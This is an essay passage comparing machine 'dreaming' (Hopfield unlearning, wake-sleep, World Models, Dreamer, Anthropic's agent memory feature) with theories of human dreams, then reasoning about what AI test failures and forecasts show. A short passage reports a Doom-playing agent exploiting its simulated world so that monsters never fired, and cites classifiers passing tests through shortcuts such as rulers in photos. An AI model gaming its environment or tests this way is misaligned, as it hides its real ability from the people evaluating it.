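A machine's dream report could match the record of its idle period perfectly without showing that the machine had experienced anything. A programmer could follow Dennett's cassette theory and write a story into the machine's memory while it was idle, for the machine to report later. Someone who believes that the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness could examine the process and perhaps conclude that the machine had dreamed. Gelernter could accept the same results and still say that it had experienced nothing.

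## Machines that learn from replayed or generated experience

To judge whether a machine has something that serves the same function as dreaming, we would need to know what dreaming does for people. Nobody knows for certain, but two theories are especially relevant because they compare the dreaming brain with an artificial neural network.

### Dreaming in order to forget

Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison argued in *The function of dream sleep* (1983) that dreaming weakens unwanted associations. They began with networks that store many memories in the same set of connections. If such a network stores too many memories, or memories that overlap too much, it may produce far-fetched associations, fall into the same few states whatever the input, or respond to signals that should have no effect. Crick and Mitchison called these faults fantasy, obsession and hallucination, and thought that a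 brain that keeps growing and learning could not avoid them.

They suggested that the brain removes these faulty patterns in three steps, and summarized the theory as "We dream in order to forget." The brain shuts off its usual inputs and outputs, stimulates itself at random so that the faulty patterns appear, and then weakens the connections that produced whatever appeared. REM sleep fits the first two steps quite well, since the sleeper is largely isolated from the world while the brain stem sends rather unspecific signals to the forebrain. The third step, which they called reverse learning, was a guess.

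Crick and Mitchison supported the claim that REM sleep matters by pointing out that newborn babies may spend eight hours a day in it, and that animals that miss it for a night or more make up for it later. This evidence would fit many other theories equally well and doesn't show that connections weaken. According to Discover, Crick and Mitchison admitted that their theory would be very hard to test, and they left open how a dream could make the brain unlearn anything. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in *The Overfitted Brain* (2020) that dream researchers had since largely ignored the theory, preferring ones in which sleep replays and strengthens memories.

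### Dreaming in order to generalise

Hoel's own theory is that dreams stop the brain from overfitting to its daily experiences. A neural network overfits when it keeps getting better at its training examples but no better, or even worse, at new ones, like a student who has memorised last year's exam answers. Engineers often prevent this by corrupting the training examples. Hoel thinks that the brain also risks overfitting, because one day is usually much like the last, and that dreams serve as its corrupted examples.

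He supports this with two features of dreams that resemble engineering methods. Dreams contain less detail than waking life, which resembles dropout, a method in which engineers randomly delete part of a network's input during training. Dreams are also strange, with people turning into other people and houses into spaceships. This resembles domain randomisation, in which engineers warp a simulated world in random ways. The method helped one team train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. An animal that deleted or warped its own sensory input while awake would probably not live long, so sleep is a good time to do it.

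The theory also explains why dreams rarely repeat real events. Hoel cites research in which fewer than 1 or 2 per cent of dream reports had anything to do with a specific memory. After Hurricane Andrew, researchers collected dreams from people in the area it hit hardest, and only those with post-traumatic stress disorder had dreamed about the hurricane. The surest way to make people dream about something is to have them do it repeatedly, such as playing Tetris for hours, which is when one would expect overfitting. In another experiment, people who practised a visual task too much got worse at it, and sleep restored their performance but time alone did not.

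However, the last experiment is about sleep, and much else happens during sleep besides dreaming. In *Sleep, Learning, and Dreams*, Stickgold, Hobson and colleagues also found that sleep helps consolidate many kinds of learning, but dreams could still be a by-product. We would also expect the Tetris dreams if any intense recent activity tends to turn up in dreams. Hoel proposed better tests. One is to deprive animals of dreams and see whether they lose more of their ability to generalise than of their ability to memorise. Another is to show dreamlike videos to people who haven't slept and see whether their thinking improves. He offered these as predictions, without results.

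In Crick and Mitchison's theory, the brain makes a dreamed pattern less likely to recur, whereas in Hoel's it learns from the dream much as it would from an experience. Engineers have built machines that do each of these things.

### Unlearning in a Hopfield network

The issue of *Nature* that carried Crick and Mitchison's theory also contained a simulation of reverse learning, *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983). Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer had come up with the idea independently and without thinking about dreams.

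In their network, each unit has the value +1 or −1, and every pair of units has a connection. To store a pattern, the network adds 1 to the connection between two units that have the same value in the pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall it, the network starts from part of the pattern and updates the units one at a time, each based on the total input from the others, until nothing changes. It usually ends at the stored pattern that most resembles the starting point.

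Such a network has two faults. Some memories are much easier to reach than others, and the network also settles into patterns that nobody stored. Hopfield and colleagues reduced both faults with a simple procedure:

1. Give every unit a random value.
2. Let the network settle.
3. Slightly weaken the pattern it has settled into.
4. Repeat from a new random start.

The rule for the third step is:

Δ*T*(*i*,*j*) = −*ε* × *μ*(*i*) × *μ*(*j*)

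*T*(*i*,*j*) is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, *μ*(*i*) is the value at which unit *i* has settled, and *ε* is a small number, 0.01 in the main test. If the two units have settled at the same value, their connection falls by *ε*, and otherwise it rises by *ε*. This is the same rule used to store a pattern, except that the sign of the change is reversed and the step is much smaller.

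They illustrated false memories with a network of sixteen units, which we can treat as eight for a name and eight for a colour. It stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". The patterns for white and black are exact opposites, and grey matches each in half its units. The network can also settle on "Walter, grey", which it never learned.

How firmly the network holds a pattern depends on the total input that keeps each unit at its current value. This support is 13 for every unit in the three real memories, but only 5 for the weakest units in "Walter, grey". Each time the network settles on "Walter, grey" and unlearns it, the support for every unit in that pattern falls by 0.15, because each of the unit's fifteen connections changes by 0.01. After 34 rounds, the weakest units' support is below zero, so they flip and the false memory is no longer stable. Support for units in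 the real memories falls by at most 0.07 per round, because each real memory shares only part of the false pattern, so it is still above 10.

In practice, the network also settles on its real memories and unlearns those a little. Hopfield and colleagues tested unlearning on a network with 32 units and five memories. Before unlearning, the easiest memory to reach came up three times as often as the hardest, and unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4. It also made false memories rarer, although too much unlearning would eventually destroy the real ones. *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories* reports that the method lets such a network store substantially more.

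Crick and Mitchison repeated the simulations and got broadly the same result. This shows that their cure could work in a very simple network, but it is no evidence that brains use it. Hopfield and colleagues suggested looking for such evidence by comparing the network's false memories with the odd associations in dreams. A dream that puts a colleague in your grandmother's kitchen does look a bit like "Walter, grey", but one such resemblance proves very little.

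### The wake-sleep algorithm

In the wake-sleep algorithm (1995), a network learns from the examples it generates instead of unlearning them. Its recognition connections run upwards from a picture to units that represent what might have produced it, and its generative connections run from those units back down to a picture.

Suppose the pictures are small grids containing either vertical or horizontal bars. In the wake phase, the network receives a real picture and uses its recognition connections to guess which bars are in it. It then adjusts its generative connections so that those bars would be more likely to produce that picture. In the sleep phase, the network receives no pictures. It picks an orientation and some bars at random, according to what it has learned so far, and generates a picture from them. It then adjusts its recognition connections so that they would be more likely to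 find the bars it picked. The network doesn't need labelled pictures because it already has the right answer for each picture it generates.

In the sleep phase, the connection from a lower unit *j* to a higher unit *k* changes by:

Δ*w* = *ε* × *s*(*j*) × (*s*(*k*) − *q*(*k*))

Here *s* is 1 if a unit was on when the network generated the picture and 0 if it was off, and *q*(*k*) is the probability that the recognition connections would turn unit *k* on. If the picture contained the bar that *k* represents, but recognition gave it a probability of only 0.3, the connection to *k* from each active lower unit rises by 0.7*ε*, which makes the network more likely to recognise that bar next time.

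The method also worked on handwritten digits. A set of ten networks, one for each digit, misclassified 4.8 per cent of new examples, while a standard network that learned from labelled examples misclassified at least 5.6 per cent. The method's main weakness is that, early in training, the network learns from generated pictures that look little like real ones.

Hoel doubts that human dreams work this way, although the names of the two phases suggest a theory of sleep. The algorithm trains only one set of connections at a time, which he considers biologically unrealistic. He also argues that dreams produced by a steadily improving model of the world should become more lifelike as we grow up. The little evidence from children suggests the opposite, since their dreams seem plainer and more static than those of adults.

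### Practising in a simulated game

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, so that a system can practise inside it. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside what they called its own "hallucinated dream" and then tested it in the actual video game.

The game was a scene from Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to use the current numbers and the agent's move to predict the next numbers and whether the agent would die. Together, the two networks made a playable simulation. A very small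 controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, then practised in the simulation, using a method that tries many variants and favours the ones that survive longest.

The simulation's predictions become more random at higher temperatures, as a language model's do. The table gives average scores at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
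| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the simulation where it had learned to play. Its scores varied widely from game to game, but its average of 1,092 over 100 games was well above 750 and beat the best published score of 820.

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost indefinitely in the simulation but scored slightly lower in the real game than an agent moving at random, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent had nothing to dodge because the simulated monsters never fired. In earlier experiments, it had found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The controller could also read the simulation's hidden state, which Ha and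 Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* says that an agent in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

Raising the temperature made these tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. This fits Hoel's view that distorted experience can be better practice than an accurate copy, and is some evidence against his doubt that skills learned in strange dreams could work in real life. But too much randomness made the agent worse. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by comparing scores in the real game, so the agent did not succeed by dreaming alone.

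### Diamonds in Minecraft

Researchers now use "dreaming" as a technical term for this kind of training. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) defines it as learning from imagined futures in a learned world model, instead of only from acting in the world. The best-known systems that do this are the Dreamer series, which the computer scientist Danijar Hafner started.

A common test is to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a huge world that is different every time. The player has to collect wood and stone, make a series of better tools, and dig deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to do this from scratch, with no human games to copy. Every agent its makers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. When Nature published the work in April 2025, Scientific American (2025)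 reported that Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes. But Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that Dreamer also did well on more than 150 other tasks with the same settings.

The third Dreamer still played the real game while it learned. In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned without playing at all. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse movements and key presses. Its training has three stages:

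1. A large network learns from the recordings to predict the next frame of video from the player's actions.
2. The system learns to imitate the players, and to predict when they have completed a task such as making a pickaxe.
3. It practises inside its own predictions and shifts towards actions that lead to completed tasks. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from what it learned by imitation.

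The penalty presumably also makes it harder for the agent to exploit flaws in its world model, as the Doom agent did.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of them and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. The best rival system, which started from a pretrained model of images and text and learned by imitation, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 also did better after the third stage than before it, especially on the harder steps, so the imagined practice seems to have helped. However, its makers prompted it with a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, so it didn't work out the route to a diamond by itself.

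Hafner and colleagues also had people play inside the simulation. The players could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulation of Minecraft. But the simulation keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other objects. Hafner and colleagues consider this a fault to correct. It also happens in human dreams, where Hoel considers it part of what makes dreams useful.

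Small errors in a world model can also add up as the imagined game goes on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that they build up along whatever path the agent chooses, and that a model with fixed knowledge fails most often in situations that only a changed agent would reach. One remedy is to let the improved agent act and feed the results back into the model. *Embodied Graph* (November 2026) describes another, a model that represents relations. Its prediction errors stayed nearly level over 500 imagined steps, and it was the only method tested that found diamonds within 5 million steps of play. The third Dreamer had 100 million steps, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

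World models are also useful while an agent is acting. A survey also called *World Models* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, which compares possible sequences of actions in its model before each move. TD-MPC2 beat the third version of Dreamer by over 40 per cent on average in 17 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Planning this way is more like thinking before acting than like dreaming, and it seems to work better for some tasks.

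### Anthropic's "dreaming" feature

In May 2026, Anthropic used the name "dreaming" for a different kind of process in Claude Managed Agents, a service which companies use to run language models that carry out long tasks and keep notes for later. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews records of the agents' past sessions and their stored notes. It looks for patterns, such as a recurring mistake or a preference shared across a team, and then rewrites the notes. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or check them first. Anthropic launched the feature as a research preview, so developers had to request access.

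Chatbots already condense long conversations to save space. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), that process covers one conversation with one agent, while Claude agents' "dreaming" combines what many agents have learned. People can combine what they dream only by telling each other about it.

The only performance figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests because the agents remembered things like how to get around problems with certain file types. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the test method. A completion rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the agents must have been finishing at most about 17 per cent of these tasks beforehand. Tasks they could mostly do already would have less room to improve. Anthropic's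 other figures, including an increase of up to 10 points in task success, come from its own tests of a separate feature called outcomes, which has a second model grade the work.

The feature resembles memory consolidation more than any other process in sleep. Researchers first found memory replay in rats, whose brain cells partly repeat patterns of activity from earlier in the day. Replay happens both in deep sleep and during quiet rest while awake, so it isn't specific to dreaming. Ha and Schmidhuber cite a review of this research that describes replay as less like dreaming and more like thought. Hoel questions why replay would improve a memory, since a sleeping brain can't check it against what really happened. Anthropic's process has an advantage here because it works from records of the sessions. If it invented an event, that would be a defect.

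### What the shared name proves

The table compares these systems with human dreaming. "Offline" means that the process happens while the system isn't acting in the world.

| | Offline | Generative | Useful for learning | Reported | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dreaming | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, on waking | Very probably |
| Hopfield's unlearning | Yes | Partly: real and false memories | Yes, in small networks | No | No evidence |
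| Wake-sleep algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No evidence |
| *World Models* agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the right temperature | No | No evidence |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No evidence |
| Anthropic's feature | Yes | Mostly reviews real records | Probably, on one customer's figure | Partly: developers can check its changes | No evidence |

Calling a process "dreaming" shows only that someone noticed a resemblance or liked the word. Under the definition in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, machines have been dreaming for years, whether or not they experience anything. People likewise say that computers have memory without concluding that the machines recall the past as people do.

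What these systems do is better evidence than what they are called, and it shows that a machine can generate experience while it isn't acting in the world and learn something useful from it. Whether this does for machines what dreams do for people depends on which theory of dreams is right. If Crick and Mitchison are right, the closest match is Hopfield's unlearning, which its inventors didn't design with dreams in mind. If Hoel is right, dropout may be at least as close as anything in the table, although it runs while a network is learning from real examples and its name has nothing to do with sleep.

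## When a present failure is evidence of a lasting limit

Until recently, no machine had beaten a poker champion, worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game or learned to mine diamonds by practising inside its own predictions. Some people concluded that no machine ever would. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much past failures should lower one's expectation of later success.

### How surprising the failure is

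Let H be the hypothesis that no future machine can do X, and let E be the fact that every machine so far has failed. If H is true, E is what we would expect with near certainty. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(H | E) = P(H) / [P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

P(H) is the probability one gives to H before considering E, and P(E | not H) is the chance that every machine would have failed by now even if X were possible.

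Failures are stronger evidence for H the more surprising they would be if X were possible. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.5 before seeing the failures. If failure was 90 per cent likely even if X were possible, the probability of H rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. If failure was only 10 per cent likely in that case, it rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

In 1950 a failure at full-sized poker would not have been surprising, because computers had so little storage that they were bound to fail whether or not machines can bluff. Failures are better evidence of a lasting limit if people tried hard, with enough computing power, and in different ways. Suppose ten teams try ten approaches, each with an 80 per cent chance of failing even if X is possible. If those chances are independent, all ten fail only 11 per cent of the time, and the probability of H rises from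 0.5 to about 0.90. But if all ten would fail for the same reason, such as computers being too small, then ten failures are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of H rises only to about 0.56. Turing made the same complaint about people who generalised from thousands of similar machines.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who initially gives H a 10 per cent chance ends at about 53 per cent, even if the failures were surprising. Arguments like Ross's and Searle's are meant to raise that starting probability, and they would do so even if no machine had ever failed at anything.

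Inferring H from a failed test takes four steps: from the test to what the system can do, from the system to its design, from that design to every design, and from the present to a later date.

### From one test to what the system can do

Suppose a model fails a task in all of 100 fresh conversations. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.0295. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* independent attempts that all fail, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

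A limit found in a test applies only to the model tested, with the prompt, tools and reasoning time it was given. Even a model that usually fails can be useful if its answers can be checked automatically. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 500 tries.

Another hundred tries with the same prompt would lower the limit to 1.5 per cent but would not show how the system would do with a better prompt. Finding that out requires elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance. Testers can reword the task, give worked examples, add tools, allow more computation or train the system further. Further training is a borderline case, because it may teach the network the task rather than reveal an ability it already had. Outside help can also supply the skill, as PokerSkill's rules may have done.

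Psychologists have long had the same problem with infants and animals, who can't explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare machines with humans should borrow the psychologists' solution, which is to separate performance from "competence", a system's underlying knowledge. Competence in this sense is close to capability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters show them puppet shows instead, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating object to fall.

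A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their silence was, because their vocal tracts can't explain it.

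One of Firestone's three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer is to give the machine human limitations. Bishop relied on the fact that invisible changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. But networks receive every pixel of an image, whereas people see it through an eye that loses detail. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, they had to make larger changes before the networks misclassified a cat as a dog. The altered cat then looked doglike to people too, and people who saw it briefly called it a dog. Some of the difference Bishop noticed may therefore come from the eye rather than from concepts, though Firestone doesn't claim that this explains all of it.

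Experimenters can also give people the machine's limitations. Some networks confidently classified a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "none of these". When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Finally, a fair comparison may require different versions of the task for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but suddenly fail when the patch shrinks past a certain size. Networks also failed suddenly when the patches were chosen by testing networks. They had earlier seemed to get worse gradually, which some researchers took as a basic difference in how people and networks see, but those researchers had chosen the patches by testing people.

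Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability, and they discuss several things that can cause such failures:

- The test may demand something extra. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing. Given a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.
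- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to say what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
- Another process inside the model may interfere. A network that was learning a form of clock arithmetic had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

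An enthusiast could misuse this list to excuse any failure. An excuse is credible only if removing the supposed obstacle can be shown to improve performance. Language models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Millière and Rathkopf report that some researchers concluded the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while others blamed the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires. Giving the models a counting tool is a good way to test the second explanation, which would be much less plausible if they still failed.

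### Passing a test without the ability

Success can mislead in the same way, since a model may have memorised the answers or found another way to pass. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that seemed to recognise malignant skin cancers in photographs. One important cue was a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include. Another system learned that certain words tended to go with certain answers, which let it do well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

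The same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and would pass a test 95 per cent of the time if it had it. If a system without the ability would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system has the ability to 95 per cent. If shortcuts would let a system without the ability pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 61 per cent. A critic who suspects a shortcut should therefore say what it is, so that someone can test for it. In the skin cancer case, one could crop the rulers out of the pictures or add them to pictures of harmless growths.

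A method that people don't use isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a machine's solution just because it differs from ours. They contrast a table of memorised sums with a network that has learned a general method of adding which no person uses. The table fails on any sum it doesn't contain, but the network's method works on new sums, so they would credit the network with being able to add. This seems right for addition. Ross would deny that the network adds, but his objection applies equally to a machine that carries digits exactly as we do.

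Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a list of requirements. Some people may object that it is the only standard we have, since language models learned from human writing. But if we define an ability partly by the material that carries it out in humans, we rule out silicon computers without any experiment. Mays's dictionary argument had the same defect.

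### From one system to its design

Firestone ended with a failure he thought was deep. Convolutional neural networks, which detect small visual patterns across an image, can tell bubbles from balloons in photographs. In 2018 a team trained nine such networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, for which people need six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples.

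"Same" is one of the most general concepts, and ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone found that human eyesight, the choice of labels and the design of the task did not explain the difference. He compared the networks to the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, but said another test might still reveal the ability. The 2018 team went further and claimed a "fundamental inability" in this whole class of network.

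Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took the same designs and changed only how they learned. They used ten sets of images, each with a different type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. With ordinary training, the networks averaged close to 50 per cent, which is chance. The researchers then trained them on exactly the same images by meta-learning, a method that rewards a network for being quick to learn:

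1. The network begins with a set of starting weights.
2. It sees four to ten labelled examples with one type of shape, and adjusts its weights slightly.
3. It judges three new images with the same type of shape.
4. The training program changes the starting weights so that the network would have made fewer errors in the third step.
5. The process repeats with another type of shape.

In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights *φ* that minimise the total error, Σ *L*(*t*, *φ*), over all shape types *t*. Meta-learning looks for starting weights *θ* that minimise the error after the adjustment:

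Σ *L*(*t*, *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*t*, *θ*))

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *α* is the size of the adjustment. A trick that works only for arrows is a poor starting point for polygons, so the method favours what the shape types have in common, which is the relation "same".

The network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on all ten types. Gupta and colleagues then retrained it, leaving out a different type each time and testing it on that type. It scored about 95 per cent or better on all but three types, and above chance on the hardest. The comparison isn't quite even, because the meta-trained network is given a few labelled examples before each test. But people also needed about six examples, and a million examples had not helped the earlier network.

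Firestone was probably right that the networks he discussed lacked the ability, and no fairer test would have found it. The mistake was to blame their design. All nine networks had learned in the ordinary way, so they were not nine independent attempts, and their surprising failure was weaker evidence than it looked. The network with only two layers still failed on most of the shapes after meta-learning, so its failure is better evidence of a limit in its design.

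Firestone gives a simpler example. Most convolutional networks used to label a picture of a cat's shape with an elephant's skin "elephant", and some researchers saw this as a crucial difference from human vision. Another team trained networks on pictures in which surface texture didn't help identify the object. These networks learned to go by shape, as people do, and labelled the picture "cat".

### From one design to every design

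Even if meta-learning had failed, engineers could have tried a different kind of network. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared several designs in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They found that certain transformers, the design behind most language models, could learn the same-different relation if they had already trained on other images. These transformers were nearly perfect on kinds of image they had not seen while learning the task.

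Nobody can test every possible design, because nobody can list them all. Knowing why a design fails is therefore more useful than knowing only that fifty machines failed, because without the cause we have to guess which other machines the failure applies to. Language models, for instance, have trouble mixing their bets at random. Any system without a source of random numbers should have the same trouble, but the models' failure is no reason to expect it in a system that has one.

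The claim that no machine can ever do X needs a reason that applies to every design. This might be a theorem about what any computer can calculate, or a philosophical argument such as Ross's. Otherwise the best evidence is a long record of failure by machines that have little in common. Such a record can reasonably persuade someone that X is very hard, but it is much weaker evidence that X is impossible, because the next design may differ from all the others in the respect that matters.

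### From the present to a later date

Suppose someone gives equal probability to three hypotheses: X is impossible, X is possible but a century away, and X is possible within a few years. If either of the first two is true, every machine so far was certain to fail. Suppose that if the third is true, there was only a 10 per cent chance that they would all fail. After the failures, the first two hypotheses have a probability of about 48 per cent each and the third has about 5 per cent. The failures are good evidence that X isn't close, but they don't help to decide whether it is impossible or a century away.

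To judge when a machine will do X, forecasters look at trends and at how much effort is going into it. Their recent record is mixed. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had found the same on three other benchmarks in an earlier study.

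A reader commented under the post that the score meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looks. A model that could solve 14 per cent of such problems would solve five or more out of fifteen about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It becomes more likely if many models take the test and only the best score counts.

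The institute's panel had a similar experience in spring 2026 when forecasting the time horizons that METR, a research organisation, measures for AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

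Other forecasters did better on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue. One participant, reviewing their own predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Experts therefore do not always underestimate machines.

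Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have lately moved later. The easier of two questions about it on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, asks when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes school mathematics problems and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written after GPT-4 came out, reported that the estimate had moved from about 2050 to January 2026. That month passed without an announcement of such a system. In August 2025 the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By June 2026 it had moved fourteen months later, to 23 June 2028.

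The harder question also requires skill with robots and passing a two-hour test in which a questioner tries to expose the machine. Its forecast date moved from October 2031, when The Decoder's article appeared, to February 2033 in June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects general AI much later, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the institute's definition is also much more demanding, since the system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

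These records are consistent if people tend to underestimate progress on a particular test but expect one system to do everything sooner than it will. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few surveys and two questions. A claim that machines won't do X before some date is at least easier to check than a claim that they never will. In June 2026, the middle half of Metaculus estimates for the easier question ran from November 2026 to March 2032.

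### Tasks that stop counting

People had treated chess as a sign of intelligence for decades, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute calculation, not intelligence. This pattern, in which a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine does it, is called the AI effect. The Decoder attributes a short version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who described AI as whatever the computer cannot yet do.

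A related experiment suggests that news about machines can change what people value in themselves. Stanford's business school reports that Benoît Monin and a colleague, Santoro, had half of about 800 people read an article about advances in AI and the other half read one about trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human. The researchers named this the AI effect too, but it isn't quite the same thing. Their subjects changed their view of people, and the researchers didn't test whether they had lowered their opinion of anything a machine had done.

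If critics always found a reason to discount a success, no machine could ever refute them. Turing expected this of the objector who moves from X to Y. But critics can have good reasons to revise a criterion. Before Deep Blue, many people believed that playing chess well required general intelligence. The program played superbly and could do almost nothing else, which was good evidence that the belief was false. Critics could therefore reasonably stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, but saying that Deep Blue didn't really play chess just avoids the result.

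A revision is easier to defend if the critic can describe something that would pass the old test without having the ability, such as the skin-cancer system that relied on rulers. The flaw should be one that would have mattered before any machine passed. The new criterion should also apply to people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. If a machine loses credit for a careless mistake that many people also make, the standard is probably inflated. The critic should also admit that the old claim was false. The makers of ARC had good reasons to replace their first set of puzzles, but anyone who had said that no machine would solve them was still wrong.

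Someone who required experience from the start, as Jefferson did, isn't changing the standard. But someone who switches from Ayres's view about bluffing to Jefferson's after a machine wins is making a different claim.

### What would refute each claim

These disputes are easier to settle if people state beforehand what they are claiming and which machines the claim covers. The table does this for several versions of the three claims. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all machines, but some versions rest on arguments that no machine's performance could refute.

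| Claim | Reading | Class of machines | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot bluff | Behavioural | All computers | Many hands against strong players, or a calculation of the most that any opponent could win | One program whose bets with weak hands leave good opponents no useful way to exploit it |
| Language models cannot bluff | Behavioural | Language models without poker rules or charts written by others | Many hands against an opponent that studies the model and adapts | One model that an adapting opponent cannot exploit by folding or calling more often |
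| Machines cannot grasp general concepts | Behavioural | All machines | New cases that look unlike the examples and that no known shortcut solves | One machine that applies the intended rule about as reliably as people do |
| Machines cannot grasp general concepts | Mechanistic | Neural networks | Changing a feature inside the network while it works | One network in which the same change has the predicted effect in many unrelated cases |
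| Machines cannot grasp general concepts | Ross's claim that no physical process is determinate | Everything physical | None | A mistake in the argument |
| Machines cannot dream | Function | All machines | Comparing a system's learning with and without offline practice on experience it has generated | One machine that gains from this what people gain from dreams, once we know what that is |
| Machines cannot dream | Experiential | All computers | None that both sides accept | Good grounds for a theory of consciousness on which some computer's offline processing feels like something |

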